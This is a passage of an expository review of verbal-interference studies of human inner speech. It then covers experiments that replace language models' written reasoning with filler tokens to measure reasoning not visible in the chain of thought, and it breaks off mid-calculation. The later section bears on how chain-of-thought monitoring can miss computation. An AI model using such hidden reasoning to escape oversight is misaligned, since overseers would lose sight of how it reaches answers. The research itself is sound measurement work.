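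In their second experiment, Dungan and Saxe matched the two tasks, copying a rhythm and shadowing speech, in advance. Fourteen people watched squares flash in a grid and clicked on them in the same order. They managed sequences of 5.9 squares with no other task, 4.8 while copying a rhythm and 4.7 while shadowing speech. Another 72 students then did these tasks while watching animations in which a mouse hid cheese and a cat moved it twice. There were now three possible answers, so the experimenters could tell guessing from choosing the cheese's real location when the mouse believed it was somewhere else. More than 80% of the errors were choices of the real location.

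People were significantly less accurate while shadowing or tapping than with no second task. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between shadowing and tapping, either overall or on the false-belief trials alone. Dungan and Saxe concluded that adults don't specifically need language to reason about beliefs.

The null result doesn't rule out a selective effect of about 20 percentage points, though it probably rules out one of 41. There were 48 false-belief trials with each second task, and a rough calculation from the published regression puts the difference between the tasks at about 6 points, with a margin of error of about 20 either way. It is also uncertain whether the tasks were equally demanding. With only 14 people in the pilot, the effects of shadowing and tapping could have differed by about half a square, and each task reduced performance by little more than one square in total.

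Dungan and Saxe caution that language might still help people follow beliefs when their memory isn't overloaded, and that adults who suddenly can't use it may need time or training to find another method. Some errors may also have nothing to do with beliefs. People got a quarter of the false-belief trials wrong even with no second task, probably because they hadn't noticed that the character's belief mattered. Still, the original 41-point effect was probably due mostly to effort. *Belief Attribution Despite Heavy Verbal Interference In Autism*, a conference abstract, supports this with a different set of cartoons. It reports that typical adults could still attribute beliefs while shadowing speech.

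Experimenters should choose a third task, as a control, that makes the same demands as the main task apart from words, and they should test it at more than one level of difficulty. If the selective effect disappears when the rhythm speeds up slightly, the finding is not secure. Effort is a poor explanation for the effect if it persists when the control task is clearly harder than the verbal one.

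### Whether inner speech stops

Even in a perfectly matched experiment, the verbal task must block inner speech. It fails most simply when people pause. They are most likely to pause on the hardest trials, where a silent reminder would help most, so a few short pauses can hide much of the harm from blocking inner speech. Newton and de Villiers filmed their participants and excluded 15 of 81 because they paused for more than two seconds or stopped shadowing at the moment of decision. That check is stricter than most, but the phonological loop can hold about two seconds of speech, so a person could have rehearsed a short sentence during a pause that the rule allowed.

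Participants who can't keep up may be the ones who rely most on inner speech, so discarding them would make the selective effect look smaller. It is better to record both speech and tapping and report their rates on each kind of trial. If people say "the" three times a second on easy problems and twice a second on hard ones, they are doing less of the second task to protect their performance on the main one. The experimenter would then have to count the lost repetitions as part of the harm.

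Inner speech can also survive when people keep talking, as it did in the rhyme-spotting study by Norris and colleagues. In memory experiments, suppression seems to stop people turning written words into sounds, yet it raises errors by less than 10 percentage points when people only have to judge whether two written words rhyme. To explain this contradiction, the researchers had people spot rhymes in lists that they also had to remember. Half of the 36 volunteers said "racket" continuously, with an experimenter in the room to check.

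Detection of neighbouring rhymes with different spellings, such as "tough" and "stuff", fell from 92% to 55%. False alarms to neighbouring pairs that only look as if they rhyme, such as "leaf" and "deaf", rose from 30% to 64%. The damage was severe, though detection stayed far above chance.

Norris and colleagues suspected that suppression makes it difficult, but not impossible, to sound out words in one's head, so people give it up when they have a choice. They may stop when remembering a list, which doesn't strictly require it, but keep doing it when judging a rhyme, which does. Talking to oneself is usually optional in reasoning experiments, so a selective effect may show that people abandoned a useful habit, and the lack of one may mean that they kept it up despite the suppression.

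It also complicates the memory test suggested earlier. If similar-sounding words are no longer harder to remember than other words, people may have lost the ability to rehearse, or they may have switched to remembering meanings or spellings. Norris and colleagues point out that the similarity effect also shrinks with longer lists, even without suppression. An experimenter can therefore use the test to detect that people have stopped relying on sound, but not to determine the reason.

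The other possibility is that repetition blocks the sounds of words but not the earlier stages of producing language. Before a person says "orange", they have to identify what they want to talk about and select a word for it. *A filled phonological buffer does not block conceptual preparation for verbal encoding* (Gerwien and von Stutterheim, 2021) tested whether people can do this while rehearsing something else. In two experiments, each with 30 German speakers, participants silently rehearsed four syllables and then saw a picture. After 300 or 400 milliseconds, a cue told them either to describe the picture or to recite the syllables. In the control condition, they had no syllables to rehearse, but the cue appeared together with the picture, so they had no time to prepare.

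People who saw the picture early while rehearsing syllables started speaking sooner after the cue than people in the control condition, so rehearsal did not block all preparation. But they were slower than people who had the same head start and nothing to rehearse. Gerwien and von Stutterheim attribute that delay to the effort of switching between syllables and pictures, and conclude that their result calls the validity of verbal interference into question.

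That conclusion is stronger than the experiment allows. People may have used some of the head start to recognise the picture, which doesn't require language. The task was also a silent memory load, so they may have paused their rehearsal to look at the picture, which would have been harder if they had been speaking aloud continuously. And the delay that Gerwien and von Stutterheim attribute to switching could include some interference with choosing words. Still, the result makes it risky to infer that a task involves no language just because interference doesn't harm performance. This is less of a problem for a positive finding such as Emerson and Miyake's, where suppression clearly disrupted something and verbal cues affected the size of the disruption.

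Condensed inner speech, which Fernyhough considers the adult default, may escape suppression in a similar way. Slips of the tongue offer some evidence. When people make slips aloud, they tend to produce real words and to swap similar sounds. Oppenheim (2009) compared the slips people made when reciting tongue-twisters aloud and silently, and found the tendency to produce real words in both. But Oppenheim and Gary Dell had reported in 2008 that slips in inner speech don't show the preference for similar sounds, which suggests that inner speech can lack some of the detail needed for articulation.

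Other researchers try to measure inner speech instead of blocking it. *Inner speech sustains predictable task switching* (2016) describes experiments that recorded electrical activity from muscles around the larynx while people switched between arithmetic tasks and could talk to themselves freely. This avoids the extra effort of a second task, but the recordings are correlational and may miss inner speech that doesn't activate these muscles. They also can't easily detect inner speech that continues during suppression, because saying "a-b-c" aloud uses the same muscles.

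## Which human tasks suffer when inner speech is blocked

Verbal interference most reliably impairs people's performance when they have to keep track of something they can easily put into words, such as a running total or the rule that applies next. The broadest evidence comes from a 2022 systematic review of 101 papers by Johanne Nedergaard, Mikkel Wallentin and Gary Lupyan. They excluded papers with a clinical, neurological or developmental focus and required a control, either a non-verbal second task or another main task for comparison.

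| Main task | Papers | Evidence of harm specific to verbal interference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switching between tasks | 16 | All 16 studies |
| Memory | 15 | 10 of the 12 studies that used repetition |
| Mental arithmetic | 10 | Fairly good |
| Sorting and categorising | 16 | Fairly good when items or categories have familiar names |
| Reasoning with verbal material | 8 | No clear verdict |
| Reasoning with non-verbal material | 12 | Not convincing |
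| Combining spatial information and finding one's way | 12 | Not convincing |
| Noticing visual changes | 6 | No clear verdict |
| Reasoning about other people's beliefs | 4 | Not convincing |
| Controlling movement | 2 | Too few papers to tell |

The paper counts are category totals and add up to 101. The review's text and summary table give conflicting figures for non-verbal reasoning, wayfinding and the number of arithmetic studies, so for those tasks the last column gives the reviewers' general conclusion instead of a fraction.

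The reviewers' standard for a "specific" effect is looser than the standard for a selective effect. They counted an effect as specific if verbal interference did more harm than a non-verbal task did, or if it harmed one main task more than another. The second comparison can mislead if one main task is easier, as the false-belief studies showed. Counting papers also gives a study of 12 people the same weight as a study of 100.

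Even the task-switching result, where all 16 studies found an effect, calls for some caution. If each study had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, all 16 would detect it only about 3% of the time. Either the effect is large enough for small studies to detect almost every time, or some unsuccessful experiments were never published, or both.

### Totals, rules and names

In mental arithmetic, people seem to use inner speech to remember intermediate results. Someone adding 8, 7, 6 and 9 has to remember 15 while finding the 6, and then 21 while finding the 9. *Interactivity mitigates the impact of working memory depletion on mental arithmetic performance* describes an experiment in which 52 people did long additions, either in silence or while repeating "the". They kept their hands down in one condition and could move numbered tokens as they added in another. With their hands down, they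 got 56.0% of the sums right in silence and 26.9% under suppression. Suppression hurt their performance less when they could move the tokens, presumably because they could see from the layout what they had already added.

A loss of 29 percentage points is very large, but it doesn't show a selective effect, because the experiment compared suppression with silence rather than with tapping. The token result doesn't settle how much of the loss came from effort, because moving tokens probably saves attention as well as rehearsal, and the difference between the two conditions was barely significant (p = .049).

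People may also store some arithmetic as phrases learned by reciting, such as "three eights are twenty-four". *Representation of Multiplication Facts* tested this by showing people three numbers and asking whether the middle one lay exactly halfway between the others. People tend to answer faster when all three numbers belong to the same multiplication table, as 21, 24 and 27 do, so they must be using their knowledge of multiplication even though the task never asks for a product. Suppression slowed the answers to these related numbers in particular, which suggests that part of the knowledge is verbal. But people still answered faster when the numbers were related, so they may also store the facts in some other form, or the suppression may have been incomplete.

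In task switching, words seem to work as reminders, as they did on Emerson and Miyake's arithmetic lists. A later study by Nedergaard and Lupyan suggests that people can manage without them. They tested people who report little or no inner speech, which they call anendophasia. These people were worse than others at judging rhymes and recalling lists of words, but they switched between simple additions and subtractions just as well. Perhaps they have developed another way of keeping their place over the years, which someone who suddenly has to say "a-b-c" has had no time to do. The study also relied on self-report, so they may use inner speech without noticing it.

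Inner speech may help people encourage themselves as well as remember things. Nedergaard and colleagues had 49 physically active people do one-minute sprints on an exercise bike while remembering either six letters and numbers (the verbal task) or where those characters had appeared on a grid (the spatial control). The display was the same for both, so these tasks were much more alike than saying "the" and tapping a foot. In this experiment and a second one with 50 people, cyclists pushed themselves less hard during the verbal task than during the spatial one. However, the size of the effect didn't depend on how much people said they usually talk to themselves, which counts slightly against the idea that they slowed down because they couldn't encourage themselves.

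Naming helps people remember what they have seen. In *Linguistic Processes in Visuospatial Representation*, Bek, Blades and colleagues (2009) had 91 adults copy a complicated line figure and draw it from memory about ten minutes later. People who shadowed speech while copying were less accurate both when copying and when drawing from memory. People who shadowed only while drawing from memory did as well as those who never shadowed. Bek and colleagues suggest that people normally name parts of the figure, such as "cross" or "triangle", while they study it. Shadowing had no effect on arranging coloured blocks to match a pattern, a puzzle that has few parts to name and requires no memory. This fits the naming explanation, but copying the figure may just take more attention than arranging the blocks, and the experiment had no non-verbal second task to test this.

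People can also use words to remember positions. After memorising an arrangement of objects, people usually recall it more easily from viewpoints that line up with its rows and columns than from oblique ones. Meilinger and Bülthoff (2013), in *Verbal Shadowing and Visual Interference in Spatial Memory*, found that this pattern weakened when people had shadowed speech while learning the arrangement. Shadowing may have kept people from describing the rows and columns to themselves, as they might normally do. Meilinger and Bülthoff acknowledge that the general load of shadowing could also have stopped people from organising the arrangement by rows and columns.

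### Logical reasoning and random numbers

In 1993, Toms, Morris and Ward tested how people solve conditional problems during a second task. These problems may seem to need words, because people usually state arguments in sentences. For example, if every card with a circle also has a square, and this card has no square, does it have a circle? According to *Conditional reasoning with a spatial content requires visuo-spatial working memory*, people reasoned worse when the second task occupied the central executive, which directs attention, but not when it occupied only the phonological loop or only the store for visual and spatial material.

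*Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment that indicates roughly how large this difference is. Producing random numbers reduced people's accuracy at reasoning and accounted for 35% of the variation in their scores. Repeating "one" to "five" accounted for only 8%, although it slowed people down.

Saying random numbers aloud demands much more than talking, so the result for that task does not by itself show that reasoning needs words. The speaker has to remember which numbers came up recently, resist the habit of counting upwards, and choose a new number every time. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough explain that researchers use the task because it occupies the central executive as well as the speech system. Repeating "one" to "five" uses the same kind of words but requires almost none of this extra work.

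In a hypothetical experiment, people solve 80% of problems in silence, 77% while repeating a familiar sequence and 60% while producing random numbers. Both speaking tasks occupy speech, but the familiar sequence lowers the score by only 3 points, so most of the further 17-point loss with random numbers probably comes from the effort of being random. Someone who compared only silence and random numbers might attribute the whole 20-point loss to blocked inner speech.

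Saying random numbers may also block inner speech more thoroughly than saying a familiar sequence does. To test whether the lost speech or the demand on attention reduces accuracy, an experimenter could ask people to tap keys in random order, which takes similar attention but no speech. If random tapping reduced accuracy as much as random numbers did, there would be little reason to attribute the drop to the loss of inner speech.

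Hagemann and colleagues also ran their own experiments, which suggest that attention doesn't fully explain reasoning performance either. They gave 60 people a difficult intelligence test made up of visual patterns with a missing piece, and used second tasks to load different parts of working memory. Loading the central executive lowered scores and accounted for 15% of their variation. On tests of working memory, the same second tasks accounted for 40% of the variation. They concluded that solving the patterns must also depend on abilities other than working memory.

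Words seem to matter in reasoning when people have to remember the problem. A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises, such as "all bakers are singers" and "no singers are dancers". In *Syllogistic reasoning tasks and working memory*, people saw the premises one after the other and solved the problems with and without a second task. They relied heavily on both the phonological loop and the central executive, and they used the loop more than people had in earlier work that showed both premises together. The logic is the same either way, so people were probably using inner speech to remember the first premise. The printed plus and minus signs in Baddeley's digit columns also helped people remember the problem.

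The content of a problem affects which kind of memory people use. In a study of conditional reasoning with spatial content, 42 people solved spatial and non-spatial problems while tapping a pattern on a grid. According to its title, people needed visual and spatial memory for the spatial problems. The non-spatial results agreed with those of Toms, Morris and Ward.

People also reason in different ways. *Reasoning strategies* compared people who solve syllogisms verbally with people who solve them by picturing how the groups relate. The verbal reasoners relied mainly on verbal working memory, whereas the spatial reasoners used both verbal and spatial resources. A group average could therefore hide quite different effects of suppression, and experimenters can't assume that people who picture a problem have stopped using language.

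### Finding a corner by shape and colour

The strongest claim for language's role in spatial thinking came from an experiment in a small rectangular room. A person watches someone hide a set of keys in one corner, closes their eyes, turns until disoriented, and then points to where they think the keys are. If all the walls are white, the shape of the room narrows the choice to two corners, such as the two with a long wall on the left and a short wall on the right. If one wall is blue, a person who combines shape and colour can find the correct corner.

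Rats in similar experiments often search the two corners that match in shape, even when the corners differ in smell or brightness. Children aged 18 to 24 months did the same in a small room with a blue wall. Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999), in *Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition*, proposed that adults do better because language lets them combine the room's shape with cues such as color, in a phrase like "left of the blue wall".

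Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues tested 16 students in a room measuring about 1.9 by 1.2 metres. The students usually found the keys when they had no second task. When they had to shadow newspaper articles, they divided their searches between the two corners that matched in shape, much as the young children had. People who clapped back rhythms they heard still used the blue wall. In further experiments, people who were shadowing speech could remember colours and shapes separately but failed to combine them. The researchers concluded that combining them depends on natural language.

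The evidence that shadowing speech and copying rhythms were equally demanding was thin. Fifteen people searched for a letter on a screen while doing one of three other tasks, with five people doing each. The speech shadowers were slightly faster and more accurate than the others, but five people per task is too few to rule out a substantial difference in the other direction. Searching a screen also requires little memory for places, the same weakness that Dungan and Saxe later criticised in the false-belief research.

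The students were also at a disadvantage because the researchers had told them beforehand only that they would "see something happening that [they] should try to notice". Ratliff and Newcombe (2005), in *Human Spatial Reorientation using Dual Task Paradigms*, suspected that this vague instruction had contributed to the failures. They repeated the experiment, giving 19 people the original instruction and telling another 19 explicitly that they would have to find a hidden object. The second group also had a practice trial. In a separate experiment, 16 people received the vague instruction but imagined block letters instead of shadowing speech. They went around the corners of each letter, saying "yes" or "no" to classify each corner by its position.

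| Instructions and second task | Correct out of 4 with no second task | Correct out of 4 with the second task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vague, shadowing speech | 3.32 | 2.68 |
| Explicit with practice, shadowing speech | 3.74 | 3.48 |
| Vague, imagining letters | 3.56 | 2.06 |

Someone who used only the shape of the room would find the keys in about two of four attempts. People who shadowed speech after the vague instruction did worse than without a second task, but they still used the blue wall more than chance would predict. With explicit instructions and practice, shadowing made performance only slightly worse, and the difference was not statistically significant. Ratliff and Newcombe changed several things at once, including the order of the conditions, so they couldn't tell which change had helped. But if people can't combine shape and colour without inner speech, clearer instructions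 shouldn't have made much difference.

Imagining letters reduced performance to about its level in the all-white room. Ratliff and Newcombe took this as evidence that shadowing speech may interfere with spatial processing as well as language. But the comparison between shadowing and imagining letters is weaker than it looks, because the reported p-value of .05 appears to come from a one-sided test, and people also spoke while imagining the letters, though only to say "yes" and "no".

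In *Spatial reorientation*, Hupbach, Hardt and colleagues (2007) also didn't find this result in a larger, square room. Shadowing speech didn't stop people from using features such as the colour of a wall, but a spatial task that required them to keep track of frequently changing directions did impair them. The study shows that people can use such features without talking to themselves. It doesn't directly contradict the 1999 result, because a square room gives different information from a rectangular one.

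Bek and colleagues tried to separate the sounds of language from its words and grammar. In a rectangular room with a white landmark on one wall, people shadowed either prose or meaningless syllables. If they needed words and grammar to combine the landmark with the shape of the room, shadowing prose should have reduced accuracy more. Accuracy was well above chance with both tasks, and slightly but not significantly lower with the syllables. The experiment didn't test people with the landmark but without shadowing, so it can't show how much shadowing reduced accuracy overall. In a later study, *Dual-Task Interference in Spatial Reorientation*, shadowing prose disrupted people only when the instructions were unclear and extra visual information also distracted them.

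Evidence from animals and children makes it even less likely that combining shape and colour requires language. Ratliff and Newcombe cite experiments in which chickens, pigeons, fish and monkeys combined them, and a study in which children aged 17 to 24 months used a landmark when the room was four times as large. Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues' result still shows that shadowing speech disrupts people in some conditions, but the later experiments give little support to the claim that people need language to succeed.

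### Suppression compared with brain damage

Another way to study what language contributes is to test people with aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain injury that can affect speaking, understanding or both. Juliana Baldo and colleagues gave such patients the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person matches cards by colour, shape or number without knowing which rule applies. The examiner says only whether each match is correct and sometimes changes the rule without warning, so the person has to notice the change and find the new rule.

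In 2005, Baldo and colleagues reported that, among 41 stroke patients, those with more severe language problems did worse on the test. The severity of their language problems was not related to their scores on a puzzle with patterned blocks. The paper also included an experiment on healthy people. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) cites the 2005 paper among studies in which suppression disrupted problem-solving, and adds that non-verbal distractions such as tapping were much less disruptive.

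The agreement between the patients and the healthy people is encouraging because the two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses. Suppression adds a second task, while a stroke damages brain tissue. But suppression and aphasia may affect different parts of language. In the 2015 study, Baldo and colleagues tested 81 patients with damage to the left side of the brain, 17 of whom had taken part in the earlier study. Patients with aphasia completed an average of 2.6 of the 6 sorting categories, compared with 4.4 for patients without it. Patients who understood speech better tended to score higher, but scores had no significant relationship with fluency, naming or the ability to repeat phrases. Repeating a syllable mainly disrupts speech production, and people can usually still understand language while doing it. Suppression therefore poorly imitates the kind of aphasia that best predicted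 failure on the test.

The patients with aphasia also had more brain damage, averaging 126 cubic centimetres compared with 35 in those without aphasia. Baldo and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, and the result didn't change. But adjusting for the size of the damage doesn't account for its location, and a large stroke could affect both language and nearby areas needed for problem solving.

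A second comparison in the same study is less persuasive. Patients with aphasia scored 35% on a test of putting pictures in order to tell a story, against 61% for other patients. On a test of spotting what was missing from a picture, which requires less reasoning, they scored 49% against 69%. Baldo and colleagues emphasise that only the story test showed a significant difference. But the gaps were 26 and 19.5 points, and they don't report a test of whether the gaps differed from each other, which they did by only 6.5 points.

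They also describe a deaf woman, whom they call Chelsea, who had almost no exposure to language until she received hearing aids at 32. She later did as well as most people at spotting missing parts of pictures, but poorly at putting pictures in order. On a test of visual patterns, she solved all the items that only required completing a pattern, but 20% of those that required working out relationships. Unlike the stroke patients, she had no known brain damage that could explain this. However, she had also missed school, and 32 years without language could have affected how she learned to solve problems, even if adults don't need inner speech to solve them.

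In 2009, Lupyan tried to reproduce a more specific pattern from aphasia in healthy people. L.E.W., a patient who had great difficulty naming things, was also poor at choosing the odd one out of three objects by colour or size, but much better at judging how people use the objects. Lupyan gave 36 students similar problems. By colour, the odd one out of corn, a carrot and an orange is the corn. By theme, the odd one out of a potato, a balloon and a cake is the potato, because the others belong at a party.

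Half the students saw pictures and half saw printed words. On some trials, they also had to rehearse a nine-digit number. Rehearsing the number slowed their judgments by about 0.3 seconds on average, and the effect was significant for colour and size but not for theme. The same pattern appeared with printed words, so the slowing wasn't just due to difficulty recognising the pictures. Lupyan's explanation is that a word such as "orange" helps people focus on one property of an object and ignore the rest.

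As a control, another 33 students remembered the positions of nine dots. This had no reliable effect on their speed, although it slowed a separate group's search for a letter on a screen as much as remembering digits did. Remembering digits slowed colour and size judgments significantly more than remembering dots did. But that analysis didn't test whether the difference was greater for colour and size than for theme, and the test that included all three factors wasn't significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that remembering digits slows these judgments more than remembering dots does, but weaker evidence that it reproduces L.E.W.'s particular pattern.

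### When blocking speech helps

Blocking inner speech occasionally improves performance. In 1992, Maria Brandimonte, Graham Hitch and Dorothy Bishop had people memorise drawings and then mentally remove part of each one to discover another object in what remained. People did better with easily named drawings if they had suppressed inner speech while learning them. This may be because someone who stores a drawing as a word remembers less of its exact shape, which they need to find the other object.

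Nedergaard, Wallentin and Lupyan mention this loss of visual detail and the time it takes to put something into words among the possible reasons for improvements. If the naming explanation is right, suppression should help most with things that are easy to name and much less with shapes that have no obvious name. Brandimonte and colleagues' results followed this pattern.

Faster responses are harder to interpret. In Bek and colleagues' drawing experiment, people who shadowed meaningless syllables finished their drawings from memory sooner than people who shadowed prose or nothing. Their drawings weren't significantly less accurate, so perhaps they saved time by not describing the figure to themselves. But they may also have hurried to finish an unpleasant task, or drawn to the steady rhythm of the syllables. The difference may also be due to chance, since it was one significant result among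 several measures.

In the same experiment, people who shadowed while copying the figure finished their later drawings sooner, but those drawings were less accurate. They probably remembered less of the figure and so had less to draw. In Baddeley and Hitch's experiment, by contrast, people made fewer errors while counting to six than in silence but took longer, so they may just have been more careful. An improvement in speed or accuracy is convincing only if the other doesn't get worse.

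### How to read a null result

A task may involve language even if people do it equally well under suppression. They may have continued to use inner speech, as in the rhyme-spotting experiments, or switched to a different method. The suppression may also have been too light. De Livio and colleagues point out that suppression at a faster pace takes more working memory, so two studies can both report "no effect of articulatory suppression" after giving people quite different amounts to do.

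Suppression may also occupy the wrong part of language. If a task depended on sentence structure, a person might do it just as well while repeating a syllable. Bek and colleagues' comparison of prose and syllables addresses this problem well, since both tasks occupy speech but only prose has words and grammar.

Language may have mattered earlier in life, too. Nedergaard, Wallentin and Lupyan found little evidence that verbal interference specifically harms adults' reasoning about other people's beliefs, but other research suggests that language is important while children are learning to do this. Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues report that in children aged five to seven, the ability to use "left" and "right" in speech correlated with success at finding objects beside a coloured wall. The children could have learned through words to notice a relationship that they later recognised without them,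 and blocking inner speech in an adult can't undo that learning.

A null result is therefore most useful as evidence against the claim that people need inner speech while they do a task. If they succeed while inner speech is thoroughly blocked, and the data rule out more than a small loss in performance, that claim is probably wrong. Testing whether people often use inner speech for the task also requires evidence of what they do when it isn't blocked.

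## How to replace written reasoning with filler, and what it does to accuracy

An experimenter can't be sure that a person who keeps saying "the" has stopped talking silently to themselves. A language model is easier to check because the experimenter can supply every token between the question and the answer and read anything the model adds. The experimenter still has to decide what filler to use, how much, where to put it, and how to stop the model from reasoning anyway. Some of these decisions change accuracy by much more than filler typically improves it.

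### Building the prompt

The filler should be the same for every question, so that it can't carry information about any particular one. Dots, counting and the alphabet all meet this condition. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) used 17 fixed sequences, including Fibonacci numbers, animal names, US states and the word "pause" repeated. A fixed sequence can still influence the model. A list of animals might prompt it to continue the list, and a row of numbers might make some numerical answers more likely. Several kinds of filler are therefore worth trying. If dots, counting and dummy Latin text all raise accuracy equally, the gain probably doesn't come from what any of them mean.

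Matching the filler to the length of the reasoning requires counting tokens, because a single number or word can be more than one token. In the models that Baherwani and colleagues compared, counting from 1 to 100 takes about 200 tokens. Researchers who only want to know whether filler can help have less need to match the lengths, and they often try several and report a good one. This slightly exaggerates the gain if they use the same problems to choose the length and to measure the gain.

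The filler has to come after the question, because the model can't use filler tokens to work on a question it hasn't read yet. Early filler is a useful control because it adds the same number of tokens to the prompt. Baherwani and colleagues tested this by having Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 multiply pairs of four-digit numbers. Repeating "pause" after the question raised accuracy from 71.8% to 80.7%. Repeating it before the question gave 73.4%, a gain small enough to be noise. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, also found no gain from early filler in the models they tested.

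Most experimenters first show the model a few solved problems so that it picks up the answer format. If these examples go straight from question to answer, 200 dots after the real question will look out of place. Baherwani and colleagues and Brauer and colleagues therefore put filler in the examples too, but this means the filler and no-filler prompts also differ in the examples. With ten examples and 200 filler tokens each time, the filler prompt has 2,200 extra tokens, only 200 of which come after the final question. An experimenter could separate the effect of filler in the examples from its effect after the final question by also testing each alone.

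Either the experimenter or the model can write the filler. Filler inserted by the experimenter is always complete and correct. Self-generated filler is more like a chain of thought, which the model also writes one token at a time, but the model may make mistakes in it or refuse to produce it. The choice made little difference to Opus 4.5's accuracy on multiplication, which was 82.0% when the model wrote "pause" repeatedly itself and 80.7% when the researchers inserted the same text. Brauer and colleagues told Kimi K2.5 to write filler instead of reasoning in words, and it did so in 71% of attempts. On those attempts, its accuracy on systems of equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with 25 numbers. The other 29% of attempts may have involved harder problems, in which case leaving them out would overstate the benefit of filler.

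### Keeping the model from reasoning

To get a direct answer, researchers switch off any separate reasoning mode and tell the model to reply with only the answer. Where the provider allows it, they also start the model's reply themselves, usually with "Answer:", so that the model is likely to give the answer next. Instructions alone often fail. When Baherwani and colleagues asked Opus 4.5 to write out a count before answering arithmetic problems, it wrote real reasoning in about 60% of its replies, and the later Opus 4.6 did so in about 90%.

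When a model reasons instead of writing filler, researchers can discard the reply or mark it wrong, and both can distort the result. Suppose a model can answer 50 of 100 problems directly, and it reasons on 40 of the 50 it can't. Discarding those 40 replies leaves 50 correct answers out of 60, so its accuracy appears to be 83%. Marking them wrong gives the true figure of 50%. But if the model also reasons about problems it could have answered directly, marking those replies wrong understates its accuracy.

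Opus 4.5 scored 45.8% on arithmetic when it answered directly. After counting, it scored 57.0% when the researchers prefilled "Answer:", which almost always kept it from reasoning. When they instead discarded the replies that contained reasoning, it scored 67.4% after counting. Discarding replies would have nearly doubled the apparent gain from filler, from 11.2 points to 21.6.

The providers of Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 don't allow prefilling, so Baherwani and colleagues warn that the results for these models may have this problem. These results include the largest gain in the study, Opus 4.6's rise from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic. The published margins of error imply that only about 400 of its 1,000 direct answers, and fewer than 100 of its answers after filler, remained after the discarding. The two percentages probably describe quite different sets of problems, so the 30-point rise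 shouldn't count as a filler gain.

### Testing the same problems twice

A model can answer every problem both with and without filler, and unlike a person it won't get tired or remember its first attempt. Most problems come out the same both times, because the easy ones are right and the hard ones are wrong. A paired test looks only at the problems whose result changes. McNemar's test, a common choice for right-or-wrong answers, uses the number that went from wrong to right (b) and the number that went from right to wrong (c):

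z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

A z above about 2 is significant at the usual 5% level. In an invented example with 1,000 problems, filler raises accuracy from 45% to 48%, with b = 70 and c = 40. Then z = 30/√110, or about 2.9. An unpaired test, which treats the two percentages as if they came from different problems, gives a z of only about 1.3, so an experimenter who used it could easily miss a real gain of 3 points.

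Filler can change answers from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Brauer and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3 1,500 problems that each required adding two numerical facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Counting filler raised accuracy by only about 3 points, but it corrected 135 wrong answers. The p-value of about 0.0005 implies that roughly 80 answers changed from right to wrong.

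Filler didn't necessarily confuse the model on those 80, because randomness in how the model picks its tokens could have changed some answers anyway. Experimenters should probably include a second run of direct answers to show how many changes to expect from chance.

### The first results, in 2023

Lanham and colleagues matched the length of filler to the length of reasoning more carefully than most later researchers have. They tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight collections of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they sampled the model's reasoning 100 times, and the samples averaged four sentences. The researchers then replaced the reasoning with dots, starting from none and adding five tokens at a time until the filler was as long as the longest sample.

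With the dots, accuracy didn't rise on any of the eight collections and fell slightly on some, perhaps because the model had rarely seen such long rows of dots in training. But written reasoning itself helped much only on the algebra problems, where it raised accuracy by 15 points. It raised accuracy by less than 5 points on six other collections and lowered it by almost 5 points on the last, which involved picking the right continuation of a text. The evidence that filler doesn't raise accuracy therefore came mostly from one model's answers to algebra problems.

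In the same year, Sachan had models write the filler themselves after three worked examples. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 didn't benefit, and they often made mistakes in the filler, such as skipping a number while counting to 20. GPT-3 didn't benefit either, even when Sachan measured the probability it assigned to the correct answer, which can reveal improvements too small to change the answer.

GPT-4 was the exception, gaining about 10 percentage points on a set of primary-school word problems. It showed no improvement on quadratic sequences and no clear trend on additions or greatest common divisors. The gain on word problems was statistically significant and appeared again with a slightly different prompt. Sachan couldn't explain what was special about these problems.

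At the time, it was reasonable to think that ordinary training didn't teach models to use filler. But *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that special training could teach them to use it on two algorithmic tasks.

### Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 competition problems

Ryan Greenblatt tested newer models in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (December 2025). He first needed problems whose answers the models hadn't memorised. On several well-known collections of competition problems, Opus 4.5 got 80–90% right without any reasoning, and its accuracy was unrelated to the problems' difficulty. It had very likely seen the answers in training. Direct-answer scores on such problems measure memory and leave little room for filler to help.

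Greenblatt assembled 907 fairly easy math problems. About 600 came from MATHCOUNTS, an American competition for middle-school students, and most of the others came from Hungarian high-school competitions. In one problem, the model has to work out how many ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs. The prompt contained ten worked examples and an instruction to reply with just a number. In the filler condition, the numbers from 1 to 300 followed each problem.

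Opus 4.5 got 45.2% right when it answered directly and 51.0% right after counting to 300. A paired test gave a p-value of about 0.0000004, whereas an unpaired test on the same percentages would have given about 0.01. Other filler worked about as well, with 50% accuracy for dots and 51% for 300 words of lorem ipsum, a placeholder text in dummy Latin.

The prompt told the model that the filler would give it "extra space to process the problem". A reader suggested that this sentence, or the unusual prompt as a whole, might simply have signalled that a correct answer mattered. Greenblatt tested this by trying four versions of the prompt with Opus 4.5.

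| What the prompt said about filler | Filler present | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (direct answer) | No | 45.2% |
| It gives extra space to process the problem | Yes | 51.1% |
| Nothing | Yes | 50.4% |
| It is a distraction | Yes | 51.1% |
| It gives extra space to process the problem | No | 45.8% |

In the last row, the model got the encouraging message without the filler, as a kind of placebo, and its accuracy hardly changed. Calling the filler a distraction made no difference. The gain evidently came from the filler and not from how it was described. This check can't rule out that the filler itself acted as some kind of signal.

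Greenblatt also let Opus 4.5 reason before answering, with a limit of 12,000 tokens, and it got 90.6% right. This makes it possible to work out how much of the benefit of reasoning the filler recovered:

Filler gain = 51.1 − 45.2 = 5.9 points

Benefit of reasoning = 90.6 − 45.2 = 45.4 points

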